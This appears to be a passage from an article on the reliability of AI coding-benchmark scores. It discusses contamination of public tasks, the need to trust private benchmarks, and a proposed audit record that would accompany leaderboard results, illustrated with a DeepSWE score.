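METR doesn't sell a coding model, and its time horizons have no maximum, unlike a percentage score. As models improve, METR can add longer tasks and keep measuring. But these tasks take a lot of work to create, because someone has to design work that takes a skilled person days, and METR needs a good estimate of how long people take to do it. If there are only a few long tasks, a handful of successes or one faulty test can move the horizon by many hours.

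### Open tasks leak, and closed tasks need trust

Kim could audit DeepSWE in an afternoon because Datacurve had published the tasks, tests and reference solutions. Their publication also lets anyone who collects training data from the internet copy the answers. DeepSWE was free of contamination when it appeared on May 26, 2026, but models whose training data extends past that date may have been trained on the answers.

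Real-SWE's code is much less likely to end up in training data, but users have to trust Specific Labs that its tests are fair. The history of SWE-bench makes that difficult. Three people checked each task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published it, but it still had faults, and outsiders could later confirm many of them only because the tasks were public.

A private benchmark is also not completely secret, because its owner has to send the tasks to the developer's computers to test a model that runs there. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. That doesn't mean Anthropic trains on that data, but the benchmark's owner has to rely on the developer's promises, and the public has to rely on the owner's.

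Scale AI tried to combine the two approaches by holding back part of SWE-bench Pro. This helps the public only if Scale AI regularly publishes scores for both parts, but its leaderboard omits scores for the part it held back.

Another option is to replace the tasks often, as Cognition has done, but then scores from different versions can't be compared. The same model, Opus 5.5, scores 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 45.5% on 2.0. Verified kept the same 500 tasks, so it could show a rise from 33% to 97% over two years, however distorted those scores were.

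### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra's proposal is that no one should publish a leaderboard without a record of how far its scores can be trusted. He describes an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around it, unaware that the model may have seen some of the answers or that some tests were unfair. The record would travel with the score and contain:

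- the results of manual reviews, and which tasks the reviewers removed
- the details that hidden tests require but the instructions don't give
- the steps taken against leaks
- the remaining uncertainty
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Ganhotra wants companies to do the same for their internal benchmarks. Some published work already includes parts of such a record. For instance, Raghavendra and colleagues compared agents' solutions with the reference solutions in *SWE Atlas* and found no clear sign of memorization.

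GPT-6 Astra's 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 is a good score to try this on, because outsiders have already done some of the work.

| Part of the record | What is known | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Datacurve found 1.4% of grades wrong; four reference solutions failed Kim's check in May | Did v1.1 repair or drop those four tasks? |
| Hidden requirements | The tests check behavior | Do any still depend on exact wording or names? |
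| Leaks | The tasks were new in May, and agents have no internet access | Did Astra's training data include anything from after May 26? |
| Uncertainty | The standard error is at most about 4.1 points | How much did Astra's score vary between runs? |
| Cleaner subset | 73.1% to 76.8% without the four tasks | Which of the four did Astra pass? |

The range in the last row assumes that v1.1 still has all 113 tasks. Astra's score is equivalent to solving about 83.7 of them. Without the four doubtful tasks, its score would be 76.8% if it had never passed any of them (83.7 of 109), or 73.1% if it had always passed all four (79.7 of 109). The faults Kim found therefore hardly affect the score, but either change would exceed Astra's 0.3-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any effort setting, so a full record would include the results at the other settings.

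Most of these questions would be easy to answer. Datacurve could answer the first in a sentence, and OpenAI could do the same for the third. Publishing the list of hidden requirements is riskier, because a developer could use it to train a model for the test. A benchmark's owner could avoid this by fixing the instructions, or by publishing the number of affected tasks instead of the details. For private benchmarks, an independent reviewer could inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals.

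Disclosure may not change how people use the scores. Ganhotra himself notes that by April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had added warnings about memorization to their SWE-bench results but kept reporting them. A buyer who sees only the score in a presentation wouldn't read the record behind it. But researchers and rival companies, who found most of the faults in SWE-bench, would.
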